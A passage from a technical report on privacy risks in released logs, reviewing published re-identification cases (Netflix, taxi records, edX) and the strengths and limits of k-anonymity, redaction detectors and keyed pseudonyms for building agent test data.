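For 480,189 subscribers, 26 correct facts bring that chance below 1%. With ten times as many subscribers, the attacker would need only three more facts. The actual attack needed far fewer than 26 because most subscribers' film lists were not even moderately similar to anyone else's in the release.

To produce the percentages in the table, a program picked a record from the release, took a few facts from it, added errors to those facts and tried to find the record again. The percentages show how distinctive the records are once an attacker has roughly correct facts about someone, not that anyone identified 99% of the subscribers by name.

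The attempts on real people were much smaller. The Internet Movie Database (IMDb) is a public website where people rate films, often under their real names. Its terms of service restricted automated collection, so Narayanan and Shmatikov compared only a few dozen IMDb users with the Netflix data. One user matched a Netflix record that scored about 28 standard deviations above the runner-up, and another matched a record that scored about 15 above. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. Matches that strong are very probably correct, but the paper reports no confirmation from the two people, so the size of the gap is the only evidence. Because false matches make an attack look more successful than it is, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, had Google check the matches they suspected in its search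 data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov then used one of the two records to guess the subscriber's politics and religious views. These guesses are weaker than the match itself, because someone can dislike a political documentary simply for being boring.

The researchers had firmer evidence for two acquaintances, who gave them the rating histories from their own Netflix accounts. Both people were in the release. The researchers started with 306 ratings for one person and 229 for the other, so the test doesn't show that a stranger could have found either of them. It does cast doubt on Netflix's claim that it altered the data, because only 1 of the 306 ratings and 5 of the 229 differed, and the subscribers may have changed some of those themselves.

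Netflix was slow to react. The first draft of the study appeared only two weeks after the data, according to *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), but in August 2009 Netflix announced a second contest that would add demographic information to the ratings. After FTC staff objected and a law firm sued, Netflix dropped the contest and settled in March 2010 (The New York Times, *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit*, 2010). Netflix promised the FTC that it would give any later dataset only to researchers who signed a contract limiting how they used it. The FTC closed its investigation without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law.

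The method needs structured data on both sides, such as two lists of rated films, and chat messages and tickets don't come in that form. Language models have since loosened this restriction. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on forum posts and on interview transcripts that Anthropic had published.

### Hospital records and a voter list

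Ordinary facts about people can also single them out. In an older case that Narayanan and Shmatikov cite, Massachusetts hospital discharge records had no names but contained demographic details. In work published in 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched these details with those in a public voter database, which also listed names, to link names to medical information.

The certainty of such a match depends on how many people share the details. Lermen and colleagues cite Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population. But a person who is unique in a voter list may not be unique in the town, because a neighbor with the same birth date and gender might never have registered to vote. If the hospital record is the neighbor's, matching it to the voter list would attribute the stay to the wrong person.

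This attack led to k-anonymity, a rule that every record must share its quasi-identifiers with a minimum number of other records. In an attack on a company's archive, the obvious substitute for the voter list is a staff directory, or the professional profiles where employees list their office, job title and starting date.

### Reversible identifiers in New York's taxi records

In March 2014 Chris Whong, an open-data advocate, asked New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission for its trip records under the state's Freedom of Information Law. Gotham Gazette's *TLC's Unintended Taxicab Confession* reports that he received the data for all of 2013 on a hard drive. The data covered about 173 million trips and included times, exact coordinates, fares and tips. The records had never contained passengers' names, but each trip listed the taxi's medallion number, which also appears on its roof, and the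 driver's license number.

The commission had replaced both numbers with hashes, using a function called MD5. A hash function turns any input into a code of fixed length. The same input always produces the same code, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the code. Whong put the files online in June.

Vijay Pandurangan, a software developer, read a Reddit comment about a driver who seemed to be doing an impossible amount of business. The driver's code was the MD5 hash of "0", presumably because of a data entry error. This showed that the commission had hashed the numbers without adding anything secret, so anyone could produce the same codes.

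There were few possible numbers, so Pandurangan could hash all of them, store the results in a table, and look up each code from the release without having to reverse the hash function.

| Identifier | Format | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Medallion | One digit, one letter, two digits | 26,000 |
| Medallion | Two letters, three digits | 676,000 |
| Medallion | Three letters, three digits | 17,576,000 |
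| Driver's license | Six digits | 1,000,000 |
| Driver's license | A 5 followed by six digits | 1,000,000 |

There are about 20 million possible numbers, though Pandurangan estimated 22 million. Hashing all of them took less than two minutes, and he decoded the whole dataset within an hour using about ten rented computers. Public lists connected license numbers to names, so anyone could then work out a driver's income or guess where the driver lived. These identifications were nearly certain, apart from errors in the city's records, because each code in the table corresponds to exactly one number.

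A stronger function of the same kind as MD5, which Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* calls "notoriously weak", would also have failed because there were so few possible inputs. Many identifiers in operational telemetry also have few possible values. A five-digit staff number has only 100,000, and an attacker who has the staff list needs to try only the usernames on it. Even trying all 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses would take less than seven hours at Pandurangan's pace.

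He suggested giving each taxi and driver a random number, or encrypting the real numbers with a secret key. Either method would have prevented the enumeration as long as the city kept the key or the list of random numbers secret, but neither would have hidden where each taxi went. *Anonymizing NYC Taxi Data* (2016) simulated an attacker who collects sightings of medallion numbers at known times and places and compares them with the trips. The simulated attacker re-identified over 91% of the taxis, even with perfect pseudonyms. A real attacker's success would depend on how many sightings they collected.

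Passengers were also identified, although the records contained no information about who they were. Anthony Tockar, a graduate student, searched for dated photographs of celebrities getting into or out of taxis whose medallion numbers were visible. Because the hashes had been reversed, he could use the medallion number and the time to find the trip in the records. He matched Bradley Cooper and Jessica Alba to their rides this way and learned where they went and what they paid.

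Gawker repeated the exercise with more photographs and found it laborious. Some timestamps were an hour off and some captions gave no neighborhood, so the reporter had to rule out rides one by one. None of the celebrities confirmed a ride. Cooper's publicist said there was "no truth to this", and Alba's insisted that she always tips in cash. The database did record a tip of zero for most passengers who paid in cash, so it couldn't show that anyone had failed to tip, even where Gawker had found the right trip.

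Other attacks didn't need the medallion numbers. *Anyone Interested in Data Anonymization or Differential Privacy Should Read This* (2014) quotes Tockar's account of selecting the trips that began outside a strip club between midnight and six in the morning and mapping where they ended. Several drop-offs close together suggested a regular customer. If they were outside a detached house, an attacker would have an address to look up, though the records don't prove that the customer lived there.

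Less exact locations would have protected riders somewhat, though perhaps less than expected. In *40% of NYC Taxi Trips are Uniquely Identified*, toddwschneider (2015) replaced the coordinates with census tracts, which are small statistical districts, and the pickup time with the hour. Even then, 40% of trips had a unique combination of pickup tract, drop-off tract and hour. An attacker who knew those three facts about one of these trips could have looked up its fare and tip.

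The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission said in June 2014 that it would review what had gone wrong. Later releases left out the medallion numbers entirely, but Gidari (2017), in *Should Government Agencies Know Precisely Where You Get Picked Up*, notes that the data through June 2016 still contained precise coordinates. By 2019, the commission's *TLC Trip Records User Guide* (2019) described locations as numbers from 1 to 263, each standing for a zone about the size of a neighborhood, though it doesn't give privacy as the reason.

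Removing the medallion codes, rather than replacing them with better ones, also prevented anyone from using them to follow one taxi through the year. Removal would rarely suit an agent test, which usually needs consistent tokens.

### No known case in a job trace

All three weaknesses also occur in operational telemetry.

| Weakness | Published case | Where telemetry has it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying text | AOL | Tickets, chat messages, job names, file paths, error messages |
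| Distinctive behavior or attributes | Netflix, Massachusetts hospitals, taxi passengers | Submission times, resource requests, choice of programs |
| Reversible identifiers | Taxi drivers | Hashed usernames, staff numbers and network addresses |

Nobody appears to have documented a named person being identified in a released cluster, job or cloud trace. The nearest results come from network records, where Tan and colleagues matched wireless users to pseudonyms without attaching names, and Coull and colleagues identified servers.

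One possible explanation is that job traces are safe. Careful publishers remove the most revealing fields, as the Supercloud team did, so an attacker can't search the trace for a surname. Job traces also lack an equivalent of IMDb, a single public site where thousands of users describe the same activity under their own names. An attacker would have to collect facts about one person at a time, which makes mass identification harder but does little to protect a single target.

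Lack of interest is probably a better explanation. AOL's logs contained secrets and the taxi records included celebrities, so many people searched them. Whong put the taxi files online on June 16, and Pandurangan had published his solution by June 21. Physicists' working habits don't attract that much interest. Anyone with a real motive to identify them, such as a rival or a resentful former colleague, would have good reason to hide a successful match.

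Few identifications are recorded even when many people examine a released log. AOL's log covered 657,426 accounts, and fewer than twenty identifications appear in the New York Times article and the World Privacy Forum complaint, not counting some that bloggers claimed. At that rate, a cluster with 1,000 users would produce about 0.03 cases. The AOL users who stayed anonymous weren't all safe, since most of them never had a reporter read their searches. Finding no cases among a handful of job traces is therefore roughly what one would expect, even if many of their users were identifiable.

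There has also been little testing, partly because researchers who identify strangers invade their privacy and can't be sure they found the right people without knowing the true identities. Lermen and colleagues avoided testing their method on truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts for ethical reasons. A computing center knows which token belongs to which user, so it could ask some users for permission, give a tester their names and published papers, and count how often the tester picks the right token.

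## What k-anonymity guarantees and where it fails on logs

The Massachusetts hospital data included records for William Weld, the state's governor. Sweeney (2002) reports in *k-Anonymity* that six people on the Cambridge voter list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney proposed k-anonymity to prevent such a search from narrowing to one person.

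The publisher lists the table's quasi-identifiers, the columns that an attacker might look up elsewhere. Records with identical values in all of these columns form a group, called an equivalence class. The table is k-anonymous if every group contains at least k records. In a 3-anonymous version of the hospital data, a search for Weld's details would have matched at least three records.

### A six-row example

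Six jobs ran on an invented research cluster. The publisher treats the team, the number of nodes and the submission time as quasi-identifiers, and the outcome as the sensitive value. "Misuse" means an administrator stopped the job for breaking the rules.

| Job | User | Team | Nodes | Submitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aydin | Climate | 72 | 9 March, 09:12 | Misuse |
| 2 | Brandt | Oceans | 96 | 11 March, 14:40 | Misuse |
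| 3 | Costa | Climate | 120 | 13 March, 22:05 | Misuse |
| 4 | Dietz | Genomics | 2 | 17 March, 01:30 | Completed |
| 5 | Dietz | Genomics | 4 | 18 March, 01:32 | Out of memory |
| 6 | Dietz | Genomics | 4 | 20 March, 01:31 | Completed |

No two jobs share all three quasi-identifiers, so each job forms its own group. The publisher can enlarge the groups by generalization, which replaces an exact value with a broader one, and by suppression, which deletes a value or a whole row. Here the publisher deletes the user column, replaces node counts with ranges and times with weeks, and suppresses the team in the first three rows because those jobs came from two teams.

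| Job | Team | Nodes | Submitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | * | 65–128 | 9–15 March | Misuse |
| 2 | * | 65–128 | 9–15 March | Misuse |
| 3 | * | 65–128 | 9–15 March | Misuse |
| 4 | Genomics | 1–64 | 16–22 March | Completed |
| 5 | Genomics | 1–64 | 16–22 March | Out of memory |
| 6 | Genomics | 1–64 | 16–22 March | Completed |

The table now has two groups of three, so k is 3. The job numbers are only there to make the two versions easy to compare, and a real release would drop them.

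### The exact guarantee

Suppose a rival knows that Brandt ran a 96-node job on 11 March. Those facts fit one job in the original table but three in the released table, and nothing in the listed columns makes any of the three a better guess. In general, an attacker who knows only the listed quasi-identifiers, or some of them, can't narrow a match below k records.

Sweeney adds that this doesn't guarantee that nobody can be identified. It protects against direct matching with outside sources, and only if the publisher has listed every column those sources contain. Sweeney assumes that publishers can do this, but concedes that they can't always know what each recipient knows.

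The order of the rows can also identify people. Logs usually list jobs in order of submission, so if the publisher leaves them that way, the rival can guess that Brandt's midweek job is the middle one of the three. Shuffling the rows prevents this and a related attack that Sweeney describes, in which someone lines up two releases of the same table row by row and combines the more exact values from each.

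### Three rows, one person

The second group meets the requirement of three records, but Dietz submitted all three jobs. If the staff list shows only one person in the genomics team, an attacker can match the whole group to Dietz and learn that one of Dietz's jobs ran out of memory.

Sweeney's paper rules this out by assuming that every row describes a different person. That assumption is reasonable for a list of patients but wrong for nearly every log. *k-anonymous Microdata Release via Post Randomisation Method* (2015) points out that a publisher could satisfy the bare definition by copying every record k times, which protects no one. A cluster user who submits the same job every night has nearly the same effect. In the French physics log, one user submitted more than a quarter of the 44.7 million jobs, so even a group of several thousand jobs could belong to one person.

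The publisher should therefore count people. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* defines k-anonymity as requiring each combination of quasi-identifiers to correspond to at least k different people. This makes the guarantee much more useful. *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023) proves that if each user's released information is identical to that of at least k−1 other users, an attacker trying to identify a randomly chosen user will be right at most 1/k of the time.

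The proof applies to everything the publisher releases about a user. If the log gives each user a lasting token, it must cover the user's entire history, and two people are unlikely to have the same history of several thousand jobs. The publisher can drop the token and protect single jobs, or keep the token and give up k-anonymity for whole histories.

### Groups that share a secret

The first group in the example contains three different people but still exposes them, much as the six matching tickets exposed Gwen Pritchard's warning letter. Anyone who knows that Brandt ran a large job that week learns that an administrator stopped it for misuse.

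Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often it would succeed by chance. Their imagined table has 60,000 records in groups of five and a sensitive column with three values. If the values are equally common, all five records in a group agree with probability

3 × (1/3)⁵ = 1/81

About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then have a single sensitive value, exposing 740 people. Machanavajjhala and colleagues note that real tables are often skewed and may form fewer groups, so the number is only a rough guide.

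Their remedy, l-diversity, requires at least l "well-represented" sensitive values in every group. In the simplest version, this means l different values. An attacker can still eliminate some of them with outside knowledge. If a group contains one completed job, one that ran out of memory and one case of misuse, a colleague who saw Brandt present the results can rule out the last two. With a larger l, the attacker has to rule out more values to find the right one.

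*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) identifies two further problems. First, different values can reveal the same thing. "Mined cryptocurrency", "shared a password" and "copied restricted files" would count as three outcomes, but all three are misconduct. Second, the diversity requirement handles rare values badly. In the paper's example, 1% of 10,000 people tested positive for a virus. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as a two-value column allows, but a reader who places someone in it will raise their estimate of that person's probability of infection from 1% to 50%. A group with only negative results fails the requirement, although few people would mind others knowing that they tested negative.

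Li and colleagues instead proposed t-closeness, which requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. They measure the distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, so shifting probability between similar values adds less to the distance than shifting the same amount between very different ones.

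In the example, half of all jobs ended in misuse, compared with every job in the first group. If all outcomes count as equally far apart, the distance is 0.5. To reduce it, the publisher would have to mix large and small jobs in the same group. That would protect Brandt, but it would also hide that administrators stopped only large jobs, which may be what a researcher wants to learn from the log. Li and colleagues accept this loss because an attacker uses the same correlation to infer facts about individuals.

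Choosing t is also difficult. If a value's frequency rises from 1% to 11% or from 40% to 50%, the distance is 0.1 in both cases, although the first rise makes the value eleven times as likely. The choice is harder with several sensitive columns, and a log may have sensitive values in its outcomes, project names and error messages.

### Too many columns

The six-job table has three quasi-identifiers, but a scheduler log can easily have twenty columns that someone might know something about. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, showed why generalization stops working with that many columns. Suppose the publisher reduces every column to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the job used more than 64 nodes, which is the coarsest a column can get before it becomes useless. Each added column still doubles the number of possible combinations.

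Applying Aggarwal's model to a log of 100,000 records, with independent columns that each split the records in half, gives these results:

| Yes-or-no columns | Possible combinations | Average records per combination | Records in a group of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 98 | Practically all |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.1 | 81% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.003 | Practically none |

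With 20 columns, about 91% of the records have a unique combination of values. To reach k=3, the publisher would have to delete nearly the whole log or most of its columns.

More records would not help much. Aggarwal repeated the calculation for tables covering the entire US and world populations. Even then, the chance that a combination of values found in at least one record also appeared in a second fell rapidly between 25 and 35 columns.

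Columns in real logs depend on each other, so fewer combinations of values occur and groups form more easily. Aggarwal therefore also tested artificial data in which 10,000 records formed up to ten clusters. Clustering allowed groups to survive with more columns, but beyond 45 columns almost every record had a unique combination. In simulated shopping baskets, the share of protected customers was already falling quickly when an attacker could know roughly 15 to 20 products. Both tests used generated data, so they don't show how many columns a particular job log can include while still protecting its users. A publisher can easily check this by counting how many users share each combination.

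### Combining two releases

k-anonymity can fail when two organizations independently publish tables about some of the same people. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes an example in which Alice's employer knows her age, her ZIP code and that she visited two hospitals. Her details match four records in the first hospital's table and six in the second's. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both sets of matching records, so the employer learns her diagnosis even though each table is k-anonymous.

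Ganta and colleagues tested this intersection attack on two census databases, Adult and IPUMS. They drew two samples from each database that had 5,000 people in common, anonymized them separately, and treated occupation as the secret. The attacker knew each person's other details and could find that person's group in both tables.

| What the attacker learns, with k=5 | Adult | IPUMS |
|---|---|---|
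| The exact occupation | About 12% of people | About 60% |
| At most four possible occupations | More than 60% | About 95% |

The IPUMS groups contained almost 40 people on average, far more than the required five, yet the attack still succeeded against most people. One reason is probably that IPUMS has 247 occupation categories, compared with only 14 in Adult, so two IPUMS groups seldom share many occupations.

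Data anonymized under the stricter definitions leaked less, but still a considerable amount, and the groups had to be much larger. With k=10, the average IPUMS group had 45 people. Adding l-diversity with l=5 raised this to about 450, and t-closeness with t=0.4 raised it to nearly 1,300. Larger values of k also made the attack less successful.

Ganta and colleagues don't present this as a flaw in the schemes, whose designers never meant them for independent releases. But independent releases are likely when company archives are for sale. A failed company might sell its cleaned tickets to one lab while its cloud provider publishes a cleaned job trace covering the same months. Neither would necessarily know about the other's release.

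A single publisher can cause the same problem by releasing a growing log every month. Sweeney advises building each new release on the previous one, so that no old record appears in more detail than before. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) warns that even an organization that keeps track of its releases may have to abandon a planned one because of how it would combine with those already published. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change any published result, still provides a guarantee when releases accumulate, but the guarantee weakens with each release.

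### Undoing the generalization

A cautious publisher can treat every column, including the outcome, as a quasi-identifier to avoid guessing which columns an attacker might know. Since no separate sensitive column remains, l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to k-anonymity. A group can still share an exact value, as the first group in the six-job table does with "Misuse". *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) proved that an attacker can sometimes also recover values that the publisher generalized.

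The attack works because good anonymization software is designed to blur data no more than necessary. In the six-job table, the publisher suppressed the team in the first three rows. If the software suppresses values only where necessary, an attacker can infer that the three jobs came from at least two teams, since otherwise the name could have stayed. When k=2 and such software masks a yes-or-no answer in two otherwise identical rows, one answer must have been yes and the other no. Cohen calls the recovery of more exact values "downcoding".

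The theorem covers software that generalizes along a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent, and never generalizes a record further than k-anonymity requires. Cohen proves that for every k there are kinds of data, with matching hierarchies, on which all such software is vulnerable. In one construction, the records form clusters, some more spread out than others. For a fixed share of the records, the attacker almost always recovers values more exact than the released ones in at least three eighths of the columns. A second, more contrived construction lets the attacker recover every value in every record with high probability.

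In both cases the table needs many columns relative to its number of records, and the attacker has to know the hierarchy and how the data are distributed. Cohen didn't test the attack on real anonymization programs and knows of no freely available one that is guaranteed to generalize as little as possible. The theorem shows that a publisher can't prove a table safe just by including every column in the rule, but it doesn't show that an attacker could restore an actual job log. Cohen thinks the conditions could arise by accident, for instance if an analyst looks for clusters of about k records and then draws the ranges around them.

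### The edX students

Cohen's other test applied a much simpler method to data about real people. Harvard and MIT had published data on 476,532 students who took courses on their online learning platform, edX. Experts had prepared the release to comply with the US law on student records and chose k=5.

The release resembled a job log. Each row described one student in one course, and a common ID linked all of a student's rows. The publishers had applied k-anonymity separately to 17 sets of columns. Sixteen of these sets each combined a student's gender, birth year and country with enrollment and the number of forum posts in one course. The last set covered the list of courses the student had enrolled in.

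Cohen combined the sets and found that 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique. Many students had left out their gender, birth year or education, so a record that looked unique might in fact have matched another student's. Allowing for that, 9,125 students (1.9%) were still unique. The release also didn't fully meet its own standard, because 245 students had a unique list of courses. Cohen suspects that the publishers protected those lists first and then deleted rows while protecting the other sets, which left some groups too small.

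Next Cohen tried to identify students by name. People often list completed courses on LinkedIn, so Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiting service and searched for 135 students with particularly distinctive certificates. Three matched a profile. The edX data also showed that each had enrolled in a course without finishing it, which a LinkedIn profile normally wouldn't show.

The ethics board didn't allow Cohen to contact the three students, so nobody has confirmed the matches. Cohen is roughly 90–95% confident in them. Three successes in 135 attempts is a low rate, especially for students chosen because they were easy to distinguish, and it is little help in estimating how many of the others an attacker could name. The 9,125 unique students are stronger evidence against the method, because k-anonymity was supposed to prevent any student from being unique.

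A publisher of job logs could easily repeat the mistake by checking that every job resembles jobs by four other users and then publishing a token that links each user's jobs. An attacker would probably identify fewer people than through LinkedIn, since people don't list their cluster jobs in a public profile, but a colleague would know several of a user's jobs.

### Messages and sequences of events

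Every version of k-anonymity starts from a list of columns treated as quasi-identifiers. Marta Jansen's chat message has no columns for the hospital, the sick son or the hours of absence. A stranger may know none of these facts, a neighbor may know about the son, and a colleague may remember all three. The publisher therefore can't list the message's quasi-identifiers without knowing who will read it.

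If the publisher treated the whole message as one quasi-identifier, it could release a message only if at least k people had written exactly the same words. This would keep replies such as "Thanks" and "on it" but remove almost every message an agent could learn something from. Replacing messages with their topics would produce larger groups, but the release would no longer contain the message text.

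Search logs have the same problem. D'Entremont and colleagues point out that a query may concern a relative or a public figure, so hiding the searcher in a group of k searchers doesn't protect the person searched for. Likewise, hiding a claims handler in a group of k handlers wouldn't protect the customer Albers, whose surname appears in Gwen Pritchard's ticket.

Traces have fixed fields, but an attacker may know any small set of their events. A trace with 50 events contains 230,300 sets of four. To protect the trace from an attacker who knows any four of its events, the publisher would have to make sure that each set also occurs in the traces of at least k−1 other people. An attacker can also tell traces apart by the order of the events and the time between them.

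In *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020) measured how many cases were unique in a collection of public business-process logs, which record the steps each case goes through. They concluded that in some logs, potentially all of the cases could be re-identified, though they didn't attach names to the cases themselves. Support tickets go through similar steps, from opening to assignment to closure, so they are probably about as distinctive.

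### Where group thresholds are enough

Despite these failures, k-anonymity is easier to check than most other methods. An auditor with the original log can count the people behind each combination of values and list the groups that are too small, without needing statistical training or having to trust the publisher. The rule also stops the easiest attack, in which someone sorts a table by an unusual value and finds a single person. d'Entremont and colleagues note that, under a simple matching model, k-anonymity limits the risk for the most exposed person, while an average risk can hide a few people who are very easy to find.

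K-anonymity can be too strict when a release covers only a small sample of a population. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* explains that counting groups within the sample then greatly overstates the risk, since many people outside it may share the same details. This seldom applies to a company archive, which normally includes the whole staff.

Thresholds work best on counts. *Explaining k-anonymity* (Rijo, 2026) describes how advertising services use them. Google's Ads Data Hub drops any report row that covers fewer than about 50 users, and Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms lets data owners set a minimum of between 2 and 100,000 distinct identities per row. Both services count people, which avoids the problem with Dietz's three jobs. The rules for the search data that Google must share with its competitors also include group thresholds.

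Subtracting one count from another can still reveal someone. For example, one report might list 31 people in the Leeds office with login failures, and another might list 30 after leaving out the team leader. Both counts meet a minimum of 30, but the difference shows that the team leader had login failures. The publisher can prevent this by fixing the set of reports in advance and checking them together, or by adding random noise to the counts.

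A threshold is probably enough for a table that has few columns, rarely changes, counts people, and contains no free text or lasting tokens. The publisher also needs to know which related tables are already public and check that no group shares a sensitive value. An annual table of failed jobs by program and department could meet these conditions, and a developer could use it to decide how often jobs should fail in a simulated workplace. The tickets and traces that the agent works through can't meet them, because the agent needs individual records in their original order, with tokens that show who did what.

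## Pseudonyms and redaction in system traces

Publishers who want to keep tickets and traces in their original order usually edit them one value at a time, deleting sensitive values, replacing them with tokens or making them less exact. This fails if they overlook a sensitive value. It can fail even if they find every name, because the tokens and numbers they keep may identify someone.

### Pattern rules

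The simplest way to find sensitive values is to search for their format with a pattern rule, usually written as a regular expression. For example, a rule for network (IP) addresses might match any four numbers separated by dots.

In *SDLog*, Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 41 such rules from research papers and three large companies. They labeled the sensitive values in 32,000 log lines from 16 systems by hand, then ran the rules on those lines. The table shows the rule with the best balance of recall and precision for each type of value.

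| Type of value | Share of values found (recall) | Share of matches that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| File path | 98.1% | 66.7% |
| IP address | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| Username | 72.0% | 35.2% |
| ID number | 23.5% | 99.8% |
| Port number | 8.1% | 96.0% |

Rules work well for web addresses, which have a fixed form, and badly for ID numbers, which look like any other number. Many of the labeled values describe machines, so a missed value doesn't always expose a person.

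A small error can make a redaction rule useless. One existing rule for MAC addresses, which identify network hardware, found none because it required the address to be the only text on the line. After Aghili and colleagues corrected it, it found them all. The order in which rules run also matters. When the researchers ran eight rules in random orders, the share of web addresses found ranged from 9.4% to 99.2%, presumably because an earlier rule had sometimes already replaced part of the address.

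People's names follow no set pattern. In *Hardening x402* (2026), a test on metadata from payments by AI agents, pattern rules detected none of the names.

### Named-entity detectors

A named-entity detector is a model that recognizes names, places and organizations, partly from the words around them. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested two common tools, the language library spaCy and the redaction program Presidio, which combines pattern rules with a named-entity model. On 560 texts with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation, both found 95.1% of people's names but only 45.7% of locations. Real redaction would probably miss more, because the researchers generated the texts from templates and counted a name as found even if the tool marked only part of it.

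Names are harder to detect in logs than in ordinary prose because logs contain few sentences. In the payment metadata of *Hardening x402*, a named-entity detector found only 55.1% of the names, since a name in a web address has no grammar around it. The username in a file path such as `/home/mjansen/` is hard to detect for the same reason.

Training a detector on logs helps it find sensitive values. Aghili and colleagues trained one on 15 of their 16 log collections and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each collection. It found 91.2% of the sensitive values overall, but only 49.9% in the logs of Mac computers. After training on 100 samples from the target logs, it found 99.5%. A company could improve its redaction considerably by labeling a small sample of each type of log.

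OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small detector that companies can run on their own machines. Its listed uses include application logs. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn that it can miss uncommon names, initials and identifiers specific to one field, and that it doesn't guarantee anonymization. By design, it often keeps context that isn't strongly linked to a person, so it would probably keep Marta Jansen's remark about the children's hospital. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a separate evaluation on 32 datasets, reports F1 scores of 0.86 on invented personal data, 0.60 on customer support texts and 0.46 on invented medical and legal texts.

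### How missed values add up

These recall figures describe single values, but a publisher releases whole traces, and one missed username can be enough to identify someone. If a detector finds each identifier with probability r, and its misses are independent, the probability that a trace with n identifiers keeps at least one is

1 − rⁿ

With 95% recall and 20 identifiers, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

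| Recall | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 100 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | Practically 100% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A detector's misses are rarely independent. If it doesn't recognize an unusual surname, it will probably miss that name every time, which concentrates the misses in fewer traces. With 95% recall and 20 identifiers per trace, the extreme case is that 5% of the traces keep all 20 identifiers and the rest are clean. But dependence can also spread the misses across more traces. If every trace has 19 usernames in ordinary fields and one in a file path, and the detector misses only the ones in file paths, its recall is still 95% but every trace leaks a username.

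A second pass catches some of these misses. Once the detector has found `mjansen` anywhere, an ordinary text search can find the other copies, including the one in the file path.

### Thirteen detectors on medical letters

Combining detectors can raise recall far above 95%. If two detectors each missed 5% of names independently, both would miss only one name in 400. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer et al., 2026) recommends combining thirteen detectors and replacing any word that at least one of them flags.

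On 400 German hospital discharge letters, the combination caught 99.98% of the words in people's names and left one of 2,800 mentions of a person in clear text. In a blog post about the work, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, pseudonymizing clinical text "has become very safe".

The results support that conclusion for names in such letters, though the test was somewhat artificial because the original letters had no real names and the researchers had inserted names themselves. They also left all dates unchanged. At least one identifier of the types they wanted to replace, which included more than names, remained in 9.5% of the letters.

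The study's e-mails from the energy company Enron are closer to a failed company's archive. The thirteen detectors caught 99.06% of the words in people's names in these e-mails, but 5.9% of the 58,636 messages still contained some identifier. The detectors also flagged 38% of the words that weren't identifiers, and an agent could hardly work through a ticket with that many ordinary words replaced. Requiring two detectors to agree would leave many of those words alone, but it raised the number of names left in clear text from 152 to 1,816.

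Maier and colleagues then tried to identify the replaced people by comparing the words around each name with those in other e-mails. On the original text, this method ranked the right person first among 3,697 candidates in 72% of attempts. After replacement, it did so in 0.93% of attempts, or 3.94% if the attacker first trained on labeled examples. Both of these rates are well above chance (0.03%), and they rose when the detectors missed more names. The attack used only the e-mails, but an attacker with web access could also look up the events they describe, as the language-model agents in the next section do.

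The researchers also compared replacing names with false names and with neutral labels such as PERSON. A language model given a list of ten candidates picked the right person in 34% of court judgments when labels replaced the names, and in 11% when false names did. The model had probably seen the public judgments in training, and the false names may have distracted it. An attacker can remove that distraction by changing every false name into a label, so false names offer little extra protection against this attack.

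### Keyed tokens

The hashes in New York's taxi records failed because anyone could compute them. A keyed hash adds a secret key to the calculation, so an outsider who hashes every possible username gets the wrong codes.

Readers can match values across two columns if both were hashed with the same key, but not if the keys differ. Argonne National Laboratory used one key for the machine names in two tables of a cloud trace so that researchers could join the tables. Google used a different key for each type of text field in a trace released in November 2011, which covers 29 days on a cluster of about 11,000 computers. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, 2012) explains Google's choice and recommends deciding for each pair of columns whether readers should be able to match their values.

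The same person can still receive several tokens, because `mjansen`, "Marta Jansen" and her e-mail address produce different hashes. Maier and colleagues' program ignores titles and capital letters, so "Dr. Weber" and "weber" get the same replacement, but "Kay Weber" gets a different one. In the Enron e-mails, a person's replacement changed between messages at a rate of 37.7%. Looser matching would reduce this but also merge more people who share a surname. In an agent test, inconsistent tokens could make a task impossible, for instance if the agent has to find the owner of a failed job in the chat.

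### How long a token should last

A publisher can limit what readers connect by changing the key.

| A token stays the same for | What a reader can connect |
|---|---|
| The whole dataset | Everything a person did in the entire period |
| One run (a batch of executions processed together) | A person's activity across all executions in the batch |
| One execution | The steps in that execution that concern the same person |

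If each execution has its own tokens, a reader who recognizes Jansen's code change learns only about that execution.

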